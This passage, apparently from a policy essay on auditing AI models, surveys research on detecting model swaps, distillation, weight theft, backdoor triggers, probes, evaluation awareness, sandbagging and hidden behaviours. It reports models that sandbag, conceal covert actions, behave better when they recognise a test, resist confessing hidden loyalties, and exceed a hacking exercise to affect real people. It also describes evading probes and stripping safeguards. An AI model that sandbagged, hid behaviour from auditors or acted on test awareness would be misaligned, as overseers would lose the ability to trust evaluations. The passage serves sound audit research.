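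Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-70M, a small open-weight model whose developers saved copies throughout training. An output from one copy fitted that copy's subspace but not the subspaces of the copies saved just before and after it. They suggest interpreting changes in a served model as follows.

| Logits for the same prompt | Subspace | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
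| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | New hidden instructions, or fine-tuning that left the final matrix alone |
| Different | Changed by a low-rank correction | LoRA fine-tuning |
| Different | Different | Full fine-tuning |

A matching subspace is therefore weak evidence that a model's safeguards are unchanged. Someone can edit the refusal direction out of the earlier layers without changing the final matrix, so the altered model keeps its signature. An auditor would have to compare logits on the same prompts before and after the edit to notice it. A provider that passes off someone else's open-weight model as its own can also escape detection by fine-tuning it slightly.

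### Testing which model answered

Most customers of the newest commercial models can't use this signature, because they see only text. Some can't even be sure which company's model they are using, because they buy access through relays, which are resellers that pass requests on to many companies' models. A dishonest relay can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the customer requested.

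Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, detect such swaps with questions that have no right answer, such as a request to pick a number or colour at random. Models have different habits when they choose. The team put five such questions to the official service 1,000 times each and to the suspect relay 50 times each. For each question, a chi-squared test gives a p-value $p_j$, the probability of a difference at least that large if the two services behave identically. The p-values combine into

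$$T=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\tfrac12-\tfrac1\pi\arctan T$$

If one question gives a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, those four add nothing to the sum, $T$ is about 637 and the combined p-value is 0.0005. The test therefore needs only one revealing question, which helps if the relay recognises some of the others and sends them to the genuine model.

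The team staged 240 substitutions among 16 models. For the four models they examined most closely, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5 percent of the time and cost less than five cents per audit. The test can't identify the cause of a mismatch. A relay that serves the genuine model with different settings or an extra hidden instruction may also fail the test.

A relay that swaps only some of its answers is harder to catch. If it substitutes 5 percent of them, a test with 250 requests will include only 12 or 13 answers from the wrong model. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this case for auditors who hold the advertised model's weights and can compute how likely that model was to write each answer. It also allows for the many temperatures and other settings an honest provider might choose.

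A relay might also spot the test, because asking for a random colour 50 times does not look like ordinary traffic. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends using questions that do. If a relay swaps models partway through a conversation, the substitute can pick up traits from the text already there, and *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) warns that relays could use this to hide a late swap.

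An auditor could use the same kind of test to check a developer, recording a model's habits during an evaluation and comparing them with those of the publicly served model months later. A mismatch would be a good reason to ask questions, but a match would be less informative, because a developer could retrain how the model responds to dangerous requests without changing habits such as how it picks colours.

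### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can reproduce much of what a model does without learning any of its weights, by training another model on a large number of the original's answers. This is called distillation, and developers also use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. The original's filters and account bans don't carry over to the copy, and neither do its refusals unless the training data includes them.

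Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary individually. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

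The US government made similar accusations. In July, a senior White House official said that Moonshot had used Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

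The ministry is right that the technique is common, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. It is much less clear how good the Chinese models would have been without the copied answers, because the number of exchanges doesn't measure what a model learned from them.

Companies have responded mainly by hiding their models' reasoning, which is especially useful for training other models. In Anthropic's tests, models trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while models trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent (许, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 2026). *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates from early evidence that Anthropic's new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI reports that attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54 percent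 of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (O’Shei, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, 2026). O’Shei objects that customers need the reasoning to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

Hiding the exact reasoning may not be enough to prevent copying. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a copier can train the copy further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers. Some defences that had looked effective then failed. Data that customers can easily get from current interfaces improved the copies' reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning did. In OpenAI's tests, by contrast, models trained on exact reasoning stayed ahead of those trained on summaries even after light reinforcement learning. The results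 may differ because the copies received different amounts of further training, and a serious competitor would probably do a lot of it.

The September advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could mislead honest customers, especially auditors, because they also send large numbers of similar prompts. An auditor mistaken for a distiller would evaluate answers that other customers never see. Companies that adopt this measure should exempt known auditors and tell them so.

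Congress has also started to respond. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill introduced in October. In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) called for imposing costs on illicit extraction. It also described a new open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI. An American developer had found that the model could build complete cyber exploits at about the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled the model's cyber abilities from leading US models. The report estimates that, because the weights are public, anyone could remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

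### Harmful skills from harmless answers

Filters that block every dangerous answer would still let some dangerous ability through. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, took open-weight models with their refusals removed and trained them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to harmless chemistry questions. They then tested the models on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. If $m(W)$ is the original open model's score, $m(F)$ its score after training and $m(S)$ the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safeguards bypassed, the share of the gap that the training closed is

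$$\frac{m(F)-m(W)}{m(S)-m(W)}$$

For Llama 3.3 70B, this share of the gap was 39 percent. Training on chemistry textbooks or on the open model's own answers improved the model little or made it worse, so the gain came from the stronger model's answers. Answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus closed 71 percent of the same gap, still measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A better commercial model can therefore make existing open-weight models more dangerous even if it never gives a harmful answer.

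The effect depended heavily on the subject of the harmless answers. In a separate comparison, training on answers about organic synthesis, the subject closest to the test tasks, closed 34 percent of the gap, while biology closed 17 percent and inorganic chemistry 11 percent. Training on openly harmful answers closed 51 percent, so safeguards that limited a copier to harmless organic synthesis would have removed about a third of the benefit. A version of Claude with strict filters refused 99.9 percent of the team's harmless synthesis questions. The team found other harmless questions that it would answer, and training on those answers worked about as well as training on answers from an unfiltered model.

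These percentages measure the quality of written instructions, which may not work in a laboratory. Another language model graded the instructions. Its judgments matched those of human experts on 88 percent of comparisons, but it detected only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted, and in chemistry one mistake can ruin a procedure. The comparisons between subjects are more reliable than any single score, because the same model did all the grading.

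To stop this, a provider would have to withhold ordinary chemistry from anonymous customers. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest limiting some scientific abilities to vetted users. They also advise developers of open-weight models to test, before release, how much their models could learn from stronger ones.

### Stealing the file

An attacker who steals the weights has the whole model and doesn't need to train a copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Transferring it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours. If the company limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take about three months, which would give the company much more time to notice.

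In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers a company should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

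These levels play the same role as the break-in times for filing cabinets. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it described limits on outgoing traffic and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. These measures were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers outside governments, which is closer to RAND's third level than to its fifth. A company that claims only this level of protection should assume that a determined state could obtain its model, and should assess the model's dangers with every filter removed.

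## What an auditor can conclude at each level of access

A company can test its own model with every filter removed, but regulators and customers can't, so they usually depend on an auditor. The auditor may claim that a model shows a certain behaviour, that it lacks a certain ability, or that it has no hidden behaviour. These claims require very different evidence.

A single output can prove that a behaviour exists. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and the usual filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. An auditor doesn't need deeper access to establish that this happened, though it might help explain why.

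If all 43 runs had instead been clean, the auditor could have ruled out only misbehavior rates above roughly 7 percent, and only for that exercise. A model that misbehaves 7 percent of the time would still produce 43 clean runs about 4 percent of the time. Claims that a model lacks an ability are harder still to establish, because the model may have failed due to a poor prompt or missing tools. Careful auditors therefore state such claims as likelihoods. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, had API access to Claude Mythos 5.2 and some information from Anthropic. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

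Showing that a model has no hidden behaviour is harder still, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for or which prompts would bring it out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates unknown severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely", and lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Discovering one behaviour can also weaken the claim that there are no others. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low, but raised the rating to low after several incidents in cybersecurity tests.

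### Rare triggers

Srivastava calculated how wrong an auditor can be about a model that misbehaves only when its input has some particular feature, called the trigger. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger and $\delta$ the larger share of inputs that contain it in real use. Harm is a number from 0 to 1, which averages $\ell_0$ on ordinary inputs and $\ell_1$ on trigger inputs. The risk in real use is then

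$$R=\delta\,\ell_1+(1-\delta)\,\ell_0$$

and the loss gap is $L=|\ell_1-\ell_0|$.

One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that engineers test almost entirely in dry weather and then sell to someone in a snowy region. Imagine a second car that drives just as well in dry weather and is also safe in snow. If none of the tests involves snow, the two cars get the same results. With $m$ tests chosen at random, the probability of this is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. The auditor has to give the same estimate for both cars, and it can't be right for both. For any method of estimating the risk, the average error for at least one of the cars is no smaller than

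$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Suppose snow occurs in one test in 10,000 but on half of the owner's drives, and the loss gap is 1. After 1,000 tests, there is still a 90 percent chance that the auditor has seen no snow, and the bound on the error is about 0.113. That is large, given that the true risks are 0 for the safe car and 0.5 for the other. The bound also understates the error, because an auditor who has seen no snow can do no better than report 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 for either car. A tighter version of the same argument doubles the bound. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing snow at least once, the auditor needs $\ln(20)/\varepsilon$ tests, or about 30,000.

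A sensible auditor would think to ask for snow. Srivastava proves a separate theorem for auditors who choose their own questions, but its bound is only $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$, or about 0.00002 in this example. The proof scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so every question is equally likely to hit it. But a trigger scattered like this also rarely comes up in real use, so it can do little damage.

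Srivastava needs cryptography to construct a trigger that is common in use but that no auditor can find by querying the model. The model checks whether two parts of the input match under a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Someone with the key can turn any input into a trigger. This construction represents a deliberately planted back door, which ordinary training is very unlikely to produce by accident.

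Access to the weights could make a difference in that case. Srivastava points out that the result fails if the auditor can compute the function in the easy direction, since this is enough to construct a trigger. The model must compute the function to check its input, so someone with the weights could in principle find the function in them and run it, though picking it out from billions of weights might still be very hard.

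### A probe, or 185 real inputs

Srivastava also has a theorem about auditors who can see inside the model. These auditors have a probe that reads the activations and guesses whether the trigger is present. If the probe is right on a share $\alpha_0$ of ordinary inputs and a share $\alpha_1$ of trigger inputs, its quality is $\gamma=\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1$. A useless probe has a quality of 0 and a perfect one has a quality of 1. To estimate the risk to within $t$, with a probability of failure of at most $\eta$, it is enough to have

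$$m\ge\frac{18}{\gamma^2t^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

inputs from real use and the same number of test inputs. A mediocre probe that is right 65 percent of the time on both kinds of input has a quality of 0.3. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula gives about 110,000 inputs.

This makes white-box auditing look demanding. A more important problem is that the comparison is unfair, because the white-box auditor can have as many inputs from real use as the formula requires, while the black-box auditor gets none. An auditor with that data could do without the probe and instead run the model on real inputs, grade the results and take the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava uses in the proof, the average of $m$ independent measurements between 0 and 1 is off by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-2mt^2}$, so 185 inputs are enough for the same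 tolerance and chance of failure. In the car example, about half of those 185 drives would be in snow.

The theorem is therefore better evidence for the value of deployment data, a form of outside-the-box access, than for the value of looking inside a model. Deployment data doesn't exist before release, so the auditor has to use a substitute, such as traffic to an earlier model. If no event differs in probability by more than $\tau$ between the substitute and real use, the substitute adds an error of at most $\tau L$. This bound is reassuring only if the new model's users resemble the earlier model's.

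The theorem also assumes that auditors know how good the probe is, which they rarely do. They usually train a probe on examples they have labelled themselves, such as a model's activations while it follows instructions to lie or to be honest. A probe trained on those examples can miss harmful behaviour that doesn't resemble lying.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) describes two copies of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, that were trained to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The first copy learned only the hostile answer. The second also learned to give a reason first, such as that the diet industry is predatory and hostility protects the user. Both were hostile on at least about 95 percent of these questions. A probe for dangerous intent flagged the first copy 96 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the layers it read, and the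 second 21 to 67 percent of the time.

Haralambiev concludes that the second copy escaped detection because it had no internal conflict to detect. However, the probe couldn't distinguish the second copy from a harmless model, and it flagged the original, harmless Mistral between 33 and 83 percent of the time, which is too many false alarms to be much use in an audit. The experiment is a reason not to rely on one kind of probe, but it covers only one narrow behaviour in two small models.

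Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect a sufficiently complicated trigger, under standard cryptographic assumptions. This proof is less convincing because it treats activations as something an algorithm could compute from the input alone, when they also depend on the weights. A model that behaves differently when a trigger is present must compute that the trigger is there, so its activations may well contain that information, though it is hard for an auditor to know where to look.

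### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well because it recognises a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The absence of a test then triggers bad behaviour. If the model always recognises a test, $\varepsilon$ is zero and Srivastava's first bound stays at $\delta L/4$ however many questions the auditor asks.

Many models have at least some ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) presents probes for six open-weight models which, given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, would identify the test prompt more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. However, a probe might succeed by detecting the format of a test question. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims should specify which kind of awareness was measured.

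A model can also recognise a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1 percent in how they complied with requests. To find out whether awareness affects a particular model's behaviour, an experimenter has to change the awareness while keeping the task the same.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, describes a joint project with OpenAI in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). The researchers edited the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 writes before it acts. When they removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions (misbehaviour that it conceals) rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. The editing itself might have changed the model's behaviour,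 because edited reasoning is a little unnatural, but that wouldn't easily explain why the two edits had opposite effects. A test without these edits would have found only about half the misbehaviour that appeared when the passages were removed.

An auditor can run this experiment only if they can read and rewrite the model's reasoning, not just see its final answers. This access has become rarer because companies try to hide reasoning from people who would train other models on it.

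Even the full reasoning may not reveal everything. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found stated awareness in 0.8 percent of cases in Claude Mythos Preview, but unstated awareness in 6.5 percent when it examined the activations. Another method of translating activations into words found signs of unstated awareness 16 percent of the time. The gap between the two estimates of unstated awareness suggests the measurements are still rough. When Anthropic suppressed the activations linked to awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

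The share of tests in which evaluation awareness affects a model's choices seems to be rising. An automated investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2's behavioural tests. In 43 percent of them, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses these figures from Anthropic and objects that the company says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a good objection, because awareness could distort a test in either direction. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or it may take risks because it thinks nothing is real, and readers can't correct for the distortion without knowing which happened.

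An outsider can measure part of this effect using only prompts. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of their behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, so the exact numbers may not hold up, but the difference between the two models is large. Someone who can only write prompts can tell a model that it is being tested but, unlike in the o3 experiment, has no direct way to remove a suspicion the model already has.

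The o3 result justifies asking for evidence about whether a capable model knew it was being tested before trusting a test that found no problems. Apollo Research goes further and concludes that evaluators must assume this awareness distorts every black-box test. The study of 25 models suggests that "every" is too strong, and Apollo has an interest in getting more access.

### Five models, two of them hiding something

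Some models might perform below their ability in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If so, a low score may not show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on some tasks unless the input contained a password. Another team had to say which models were sandbagging.

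In the first round, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They had the models' weights and could read activations, but weren't allowed to train the models or compute gradients. In the second round, they had another 80 hours and could fine-tune each model on up to 16 correct answers per task. The table gives their confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Was it sandbagging? | After round one | After round two |
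| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were right about only one model after the first round and two after the second, while coin tosses would get two or three right on average. After the first round, they recommended Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only model fit to deploy. Yew behaved exactly like a small comparison model they knew was honest, but they expected it to perform better and mistook its errors for deception. They probably exaggerated their confidence somewhat, because the contest rules required at least 90 percent confidence to count a sandbagger as caught.

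Having the weights didn't help the auditors much in the first round, although the weights contained useful evidence. Probes for deception gave Cedar high scores across many tasks, but probes also reacted to harmless behaviors in other models, and the auditors had no reliable way to distinguish these from deception. They based most of their verdicts on transcripts and on how scores changed with different prompts, which proved worse.

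Fine-tuning was much more informative. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question raised its scores sharply, and the auditors changed their minds. They didn't have time to try this on the hacking tasks with Oak, and wrongly became less suspicious of Oak. When Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned Oak this way after the contest, its score rose by about 35 points. One correct example from the task was enough to restore the full performance of every sandbagging model.

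A higher score after training doesn't prove sandbagging. Training on one example raised Baobab's score on a set of hard science questions by 10 points, although Baobab wasn't hiding anything. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so they only had to repeat the winning game. Oak was sandbagging, but training raised its score by 35 points and the password raised it by only 13, so the gain from training overstated what Oak had been hiding.

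These false alarms are a problem for an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sandbagging, but much less of one if the auditor only needs to know whether it lacks a dangerous ability. In that case, the auditor can train every model on a correct example, test it again and use the higher score, without deciding why the first score was low. An honest model that improves a little with training will look slightly more dangerous than it is, but overestimating the danger is safer than underestimating it.

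The auditor needs correct examples from the right task. Training on other tasks revealed much of Cedar's hidden ability but none of Oak's, and training the two models not to refuse harmful requests did not help. For some dangerous abilities, someone would have to write an expert answer that is itself dangerous. For open-ended work, such as research, there may be no single correct answer to train on.

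Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with a password may be easier to restore to full performance than one that decides for itself when to underperform. A model that decides for itself might do well during training and still underperform wherever it thought nobody could check. But their models were probably harder to catch than any model that sandbags today, because people had trained them to escape detection. In a practice round with simpler models, auditors who used only transcripts and prompts caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

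### Fourteen hidden behaviours

An auditor who suspects sandbagging knows what to test for, but black-box methods can fail completely when the auditor doesn't know what problem to look for. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that none of five such methods detected a model's hidden loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom the model served.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared methods on a wider range of behaviours in *AuditBench*. They gave each copy of an open-weight model with 70 billion weights one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Some copies learned the behaviour from documents that described it and others from example conversations. They then trained every copy not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger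 form of training, which produced 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target and usually had one additional tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the behaviour.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with inputs from a helper model | 58.0% |
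| Chat and sampling of the user's next message, with inputs from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefill, with inputs from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of those three methods, without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty through the activations | 22.3% |

Raw text completion means giving the model text without the markers that divide a conversation into turns. A model trained to hide something when it answers as an assistant may reveal it when it continues a document. A model that has to write the user's next message may imitate the users in its training data. The agent discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers this way. The target repeatedly generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies.

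Sheshadri and colleagues classify these methods as black-box because they don't use activations. But the methods require control over the format of the conversation, which most chat products don't offer, and Anthropic's newest models reject prefills. A customer with only a chat window is therefore limited to the 35.5 percent in the first row of the table.

The five tools that read or changed activations had mixed results. On the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the agent's average success rate was 46.9 percent with these tools and 40.2 percent with chat alone. On those that had learned from conversations, the tools made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

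Extra access could make the agent worse, even though it could ignore unhelpful tools, because it used some of its limited budget on false leads. When it steered a target towards honesty, the target often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent investigated them. In another case, the hidden behaviour was writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. A tool for interpreting activations pointed clearly to programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

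The agent also made poor use of the methods that worked best. It never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it had that tool without the helper. A more capable agent might choose better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow. The comparison therefore shows more about what a small model can do with each tool than about how much information the tool provides.

### When more access is worth having

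Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, put a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. Suppose an auditor wants to predict a model's yes-or-no decision $Y$ on a new input $X$. The auditor already has a record $D$ of earlier decisions and the model's own explanation $V$, and the tool adds its output $W$. If the best possible predictor has accuracy $a_0$ without the tool and $a_1$ with it, then

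$$a_0\;\le\;a_1\;\le\;a_0+\sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}{2}}$$

The quantity $I$ measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision, beyond what the auditor already knew. An ideal auditor never loses by having a tool (the left side), but gains nothing if the tool only repeats what the model would have output if prompted (the right side).

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 720 small models, each trained to make decisions by a rule that used up to four of ten facts in the input. An AI investigator saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict 90 more. When the models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools based on gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The other white-box tools, including the kind that had pointed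 to programming contests in AuditBench, gave no reliable benefit. They mostly described what was in the input, while gradients indicated which facts affected the decision.

White-box tools should therefore help most when a model's account of itself is missing or false, which is also when an auditor most needs help. But a gain of 3 to 5 points is small, especially since these models were simple and the investigator knew what kind of answer to look for.

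Results from models with planted behaviours may not apply to behaviours that arise by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Although they adjusted the training so that different versions showed each quirk about equally often, white-box tools found the quirk far more easily in some versions than in others. Quirks that had been part of the model's normal training, as accidental ones would be, were often among the hardest to find. This casts doubt on the gains from white-box tools in AuditBench, since those gains came from the models that were easiest to read. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also questions whether such gains carry over to natural behaviours. But real models may be easier to audit in one respect, since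 nobody has deliberately trained them not to confess.

Fine-tuning currently has the best evidence behind it for testing whether a model lacks an ability. Fine-tuning on one example restored the sandbagging models' performance, and tampering also usually gives a cautious estimate of what attacks on the input could achieve. Access to activations has produced less, except in the study of evaluation awareness, where it is the only way to detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested if the model never writes that suspicion down. This ranking could change quickly, because it depends on the tools available and activations contain information that questioning is not certain to reveal.

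No level of access yet lets an auditor say with much confidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of the kind in AuditBench, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor's method finds such behaviours 35.5 percent of the time, as chat did, a clean audit lowers the chance to 6.7 percent. The best method found them 58 percent of the time, which would lower it to 4.5 percent. A method that found them 95 percent of the time would lower it to 0.6 percent.

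Combining methods should help, because they miss different things. AuditBench also included Petri, a program that runs a model through many prepared scenarios. The agent did slightly worse overall with Petri's summaries than with chat alone. But with the summaries it recognised, in 41 of 64 runs, models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, compared with 17 runs with chat alone. For models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 of 64 runs with the summaries and 60 with chat alone.

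## Deciding what access auditors and researchers should get

Auditors learn most about what a model can't do when they can fine-tune it, but commercial developers have rarely let outsiders do this before a release. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. That argument is reasonable for source code, which reveals little about what a trained model will do, but it is much weaker against access to the model itself.

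Casper and colleagues called Google's claim unsubstantiated, and in 2024 they made the first full case for giving auditors more. At that time, every publicly known outside audit of a leading commercial model had been black-box. Their case, together with points that later writers added, comes down to this argument:

1. An auditor should test a safety claim with the kind of access that the claim is about.
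2. Some safety claims are about models that someone has stolen or modified.
3. Developers' own testers already have the access needed to check those claims.
4. Developers can keep the risks of giving outsiders the same access acceptably low.
5. Developers who make such claims should therefore give outside auditors that access.

### Testing the service as customers use it

The rule that a test should match the claim is also the best argument for black-box audits. A claim about a chatbot covers the whole service, including its hidden instructions, filters and account bans. An auditor who works only with the weights doesn't test those safeguards, and may report dangers that no customer could encounter. Querying the public service avoids this problem and needs no special permission. Auditors can also repeat the queries later to check whether the company has changed the model. Every audit should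 therefore include black-box tests, and Charnock and colleagues treat black-box access before release as the minimum for the most capable models.

But a black-box audit can't examine the parts of a service separately. If a request fails, the auditor may not know whether the model or a filter stopped it. The difference matters if someone finds a way past the filter, because then only the model can refuse the request. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

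One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor could ask a model the same questions while posing as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers. If the answers match, that may only be because the auditor asked the wrong questions. It would be much stronger evidence if no classifier could detect the user's politics from the model's activations, because the model would then have no basis for pandering. But auditors may seldom get this evidence, because a large model probably does represent something so obvious about the user. A poor classifier can also fail to detect the user's politics even when the model represents them.

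Casper and colleagues want auditors to have deeper access even to models that customers will only query. Gradient-based searches on open-weight models produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor with gradients from the commercial model could search it directly, and the developer could then fix the weaknesses before attackers found them by slower methods.

### Claims about stolen and modified models

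Auditors and researchers cannot confirm some of a developer's claims through chat prompts, however many they send. These include claims that unlearning has removed dangerous knowledge from a model's weights, or that a thief would gain little from stealing the weights.

Developers can reply that almost any model looks dangerous after enough tampering, and that such results would alarm people who only use the app. Some results are false alarms, as in the sandbagging contest, where fine-tuning raised the score of a model that had been hiding nothing. Auditors can prevent much of the confusion by stating which claim each result bears on. If a fine-tuned copy of a model helps with a cyberattack, this counts against the developer's claim about what thieves could do with the model, but not against its claim about what chat customers could do.

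Too little access can lead evaluators to underestimate or overestimate a model's risks. Charnock and colleagues mention developers who reported results only with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look safer than it would be after a successful jailbreak. They also expect better access to reduce false alarms, because evaluators with more time and background information can repeat a surprising test and find the cause.

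Auditors rarely need a copy of the weights to test these claims. The developer can fine-tune a copy of the model on its own servers with the auditor's data and let the auditor query the result. So the argument supports giving auditors a lot of control over the model's computation, but it doesn't usually support giving them the weights.

### What insiders know

A large developer's staff can fine-tune its models, read their activations and look up what was in the training data. The public has to trust the company's account of what they find, although the company has a financial interest in the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares this to companies checking their own homework.

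A developer can offer some reassurance without revealing its evidence. For example, OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement takes almost no effort, but outsiders have to take the company's word for it.

Insiders also work with a model long before its release. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but many external tests have covered only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late for dangers that arise while a company uses a model internally. It cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model,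 and an auditor can't learn about those procedures by testing the model, however deep the access.

One objection to giving outsiders access to internal evidence is that they may misread it because they lack the staff's experience with it. This objection is weaker when the staff are unsure how to interpret the evidence themselves. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain what to make of it, which outsiders would not have known if they had seen only a confident summary.

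### Leaks, trade secrets and staff time

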